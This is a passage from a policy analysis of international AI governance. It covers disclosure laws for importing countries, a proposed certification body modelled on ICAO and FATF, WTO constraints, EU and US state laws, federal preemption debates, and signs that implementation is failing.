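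The country can fix this without building an institute. It first needs a short law that requires any developer selling there to hand over the safety reports it has given to other regulators and to sign a statement that the tested version is the one on sale, with a penalty if the statement is false. Two or three officials with technical training could read the reports and call the laboratory with questions. The government also needs the power to act on what it learns, even if it can only stop public bodies from buying the model.

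A local university could run spot checks. If the laboratory's agent broke into a test system in 72 of 200 attempts (36 per cent), the university could give the version on sale 50 new attempts. These would probably reveal a higher break-in rate if the true rate were 60 per cent, but probably not if it were 45 per cent. A check of this size is enough to catch a missing safeguard, but not a slightly weaker one.

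Small countries could also share these costs. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, an international body would monitor companies for any government that asked, and the government would impose the penalties. This would mainly help countries that have AI companies or data centres to inspect. A country that only imports models would gain more from a regional team that reads foreign test reports for several governments. Practical help between countries has a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit found problems there.

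### Certifying countries instead of companies

Reading a report on every model would become unnecessary if an importing country could trust the exporting country's regulator. This is the idea behind the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose. It would work as follows:

1. A group of governments agrees on minimum standards and sets up the organization.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it would require licences for models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
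3. National regulators inspect the companies.
4. The organization checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
5. Certified countries restrict imports of AI products from uncertified ones and may refuse to sell them chips.
6. A country that falls short gets help to fix the problem, and loses its certificate if it doesn't.

The organization would not normally see inside the most advanced companies, to keep it from leaking their secrets to rivals. But it would then have to write standards without fully knowing what those companies can do. Trager and colleagues suggest that it could sometimes consider a standard that a government recommends without explanation, but other governments would have good reason to be suspicious.

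The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

| | Aviation | Money laundering | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body examines | Each country's laws, licensing and safety oversight | Each country's laws, and its results on 11 outcomes | Each country's laws and capacity to enforce them |
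| What it issues | Audit findings, including serious safety concerns | "Grey" and "black" lists of weak countries | Certificates |
| Who applies the pressure | Other governments, which can restrict airlines | Governments and banks | Governments, through trade restrictions |

Audits with consequences do seem to get governments to change their laws, which is useful, but the results that Trager and colleagues cite don't show that audits reduce harm. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether there is less money laundering as a result. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But aircraft also became much safer in that time, and ICAO only began mandatory audits in 1999, so audits can't explain most of the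 improvement.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Customs officers can't see a model that someone downloads, and identifying every product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country would be even harder. A car company, for example, might have used such a model to write a few lines of software. A workable rule would probably have to be limited to the models themselves and companies that openly sell access to them.

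A bigger difference is the power of the countries involved. Aviation and financial regulators mostly penalise countries that others can cut off without much harm to themselves. North Korea and Iran have spent years on FATF's black list, but no large financial centre has. The United States and China matter most for frontier AI. If the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to give up most of the best models or back down from their threat. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation. Certification therefore looks more promising as a way to stop companies from moving to lax countries than as a way to discipline the two leading ones.

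Trade law makes this design harder to use but does not rule it out. The United States used much the same design in the 1990s, when it barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against how the ban was applied, because exporting countries had to adopt essentially the American programme and a fisherman with turtle-safe nets still couldn't sell to the United States from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and the judges upheld the revised system in 2001.

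An AI certification scheme should therefore accept different laws that achieve the same result, and give a careful developer in an uncertified country some way to qualify on its own. Trager and colleagues expect that the restrictions they propose could pass the WTO's necessity test. One factor in that test is whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Testing individual models is one such measure, so a complete ban on a country's AI would be hard to defend where model testing works.

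### When a large market's law comes first

National law also shapes international texts. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act both took their shared definition of AI from the OECD, but the convention has none of the Act's duties for developers of the largest models. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the convention in 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen posted that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", which was an exaggeration.

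Others had less opportunity to influence the text. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy OECD members. No African country took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after it had finished the text.

A large market can also spread its rules without a treaty, but researchers disagree about whether this will work for AI. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that companies can easily treat markets differently, by giving European customers full documentation for a model and everyone else the minimum. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their systems, and keeping a second, weaker set made little sense. Iradukunda (2025), however, argues that the safety measures in the EU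 code apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive.

Both can be right about different duties. A developer that secures a model's weights against theft protects them for everyone, and a change in training can affect every copy. But a developer can easily limit documents, incident reports and access for regulators to one market. An international framework is therefore most useful for these disclosure and access duties, because EU law will not spread them to other countries by itself.

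The main danger in copying an early law is copying its gaps. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only the harm from a single incident. Five separate attacks that each seriously injured 20 people would therefore not meet the casualty threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither California nor the EU has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. Negotiators who start from either text should fix this gap before copying the rest.

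### A minimum or a ceiling

Governments that agree on common rules also have to decide whether a country or state may set stricter ones. The United States is debating this now because companies want a single federal law to replace the state laws on frontier AI.

Under OpenAI's proposal, which it calls "reverse federalism", states develop the rules first, and Congress then adopts them nationally and overrides state laws on the same frontier risks. The federal law would go further than current state laws in some respects, such as by eventually requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

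There are good reasons to have a single federal law. Developers sell the same model in every state, so a strict law in one large state can in effect govern people who had no vote on it. Fifty sets of paperwork would also take safety staff away from more useful work. But OpenAI is an interested party, and under its design, if Congress underfunded CAISI, the evaluations would lapse when deadlines passed, while the stronger state laws would remain overridden.

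Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to making California's law the national rule because the law is hard to update. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. It also preferred New York's original bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York dropped that ban when it aligned its law with California's, so adopting common rules can weaken a stricter law even when there is no formal limit on how strict it can be.

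The history of SB 53 supports the group's concern. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois then passed its own audit requirement. If Congress had made the final California text a national ceiling in 2025, no state could have required audits.

Ceilings are nevertheless common. SB 53 itself overrides rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. The EU's AI Act mostly prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. California's ceiling is easier to defend because a city is unlikely to have a team that can test frontier models, and the EU's is easier to defend because its AI Office has strong powers. A federal ceiling in the United States would be more reasonable if it came with comparable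 powers and a way to update the rules quickly.

A good compromise is to extend California's equivalence clause. State duties would stop applying only where a federal duty was at least as strict, and would apply again if the federal duty lapsed. Companies would have one set of rules as long as federal duties stayed that strict. The three main bills in Congress take the simpler approach of leaving stronger state laws in place.

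For safety duties, an international minimum is better than a maximum. No international body could update a maximum as fast as AI develops, and governments with different views on risk would have to settle for what the most reluctant one accepted. An agreement should set the same forms and definitions for every country, because even well-meant local variations make reports harder to compare. It should also state expressly that countries may adopt stricter safety rules. Otherwise, a company could cite the WTO's preference for international standards to argue that the minimum is also the maximum.

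### Signs that implementation is failing

The easiest sign to check is whether a country has put a specific office in charge. A foreign government with an urgent warning should be able to find out which office that is. Schwab and colleagues found that about four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI in their sample have mandates that predate the technology. An older regulator can do the job well and may have more enforcement experience than a new one. But a data protection authority whose mandate covers only personal data may have no power to examine a model that helps people make weapons.

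A missing budget is harder to spot because the law can look complete without one. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but this part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A government that joins an international framework should publish how many staff it has assigned to the framework and their budget for the next two years. If it can't, other members should not rely on its tests or inspections.

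Many authorities also have no legal power to obtain information. Only 22 per cent of the provisions Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Such a body can do good work while companies cooperate, as the UK's institute has, but its lack of legal power becomes a problem when a company refuses.

Members of a framework could test for all of this with a drill. Each responsible office would request one specified document, such as the full version of a redacted safety report, from a developer that sells in its country, and have 30 days to get it. Some governments would discover that nobody knew which office was responsible for asking. Others would find that the developer could lawfully refuse, and would learn which law to change before a real emergency.
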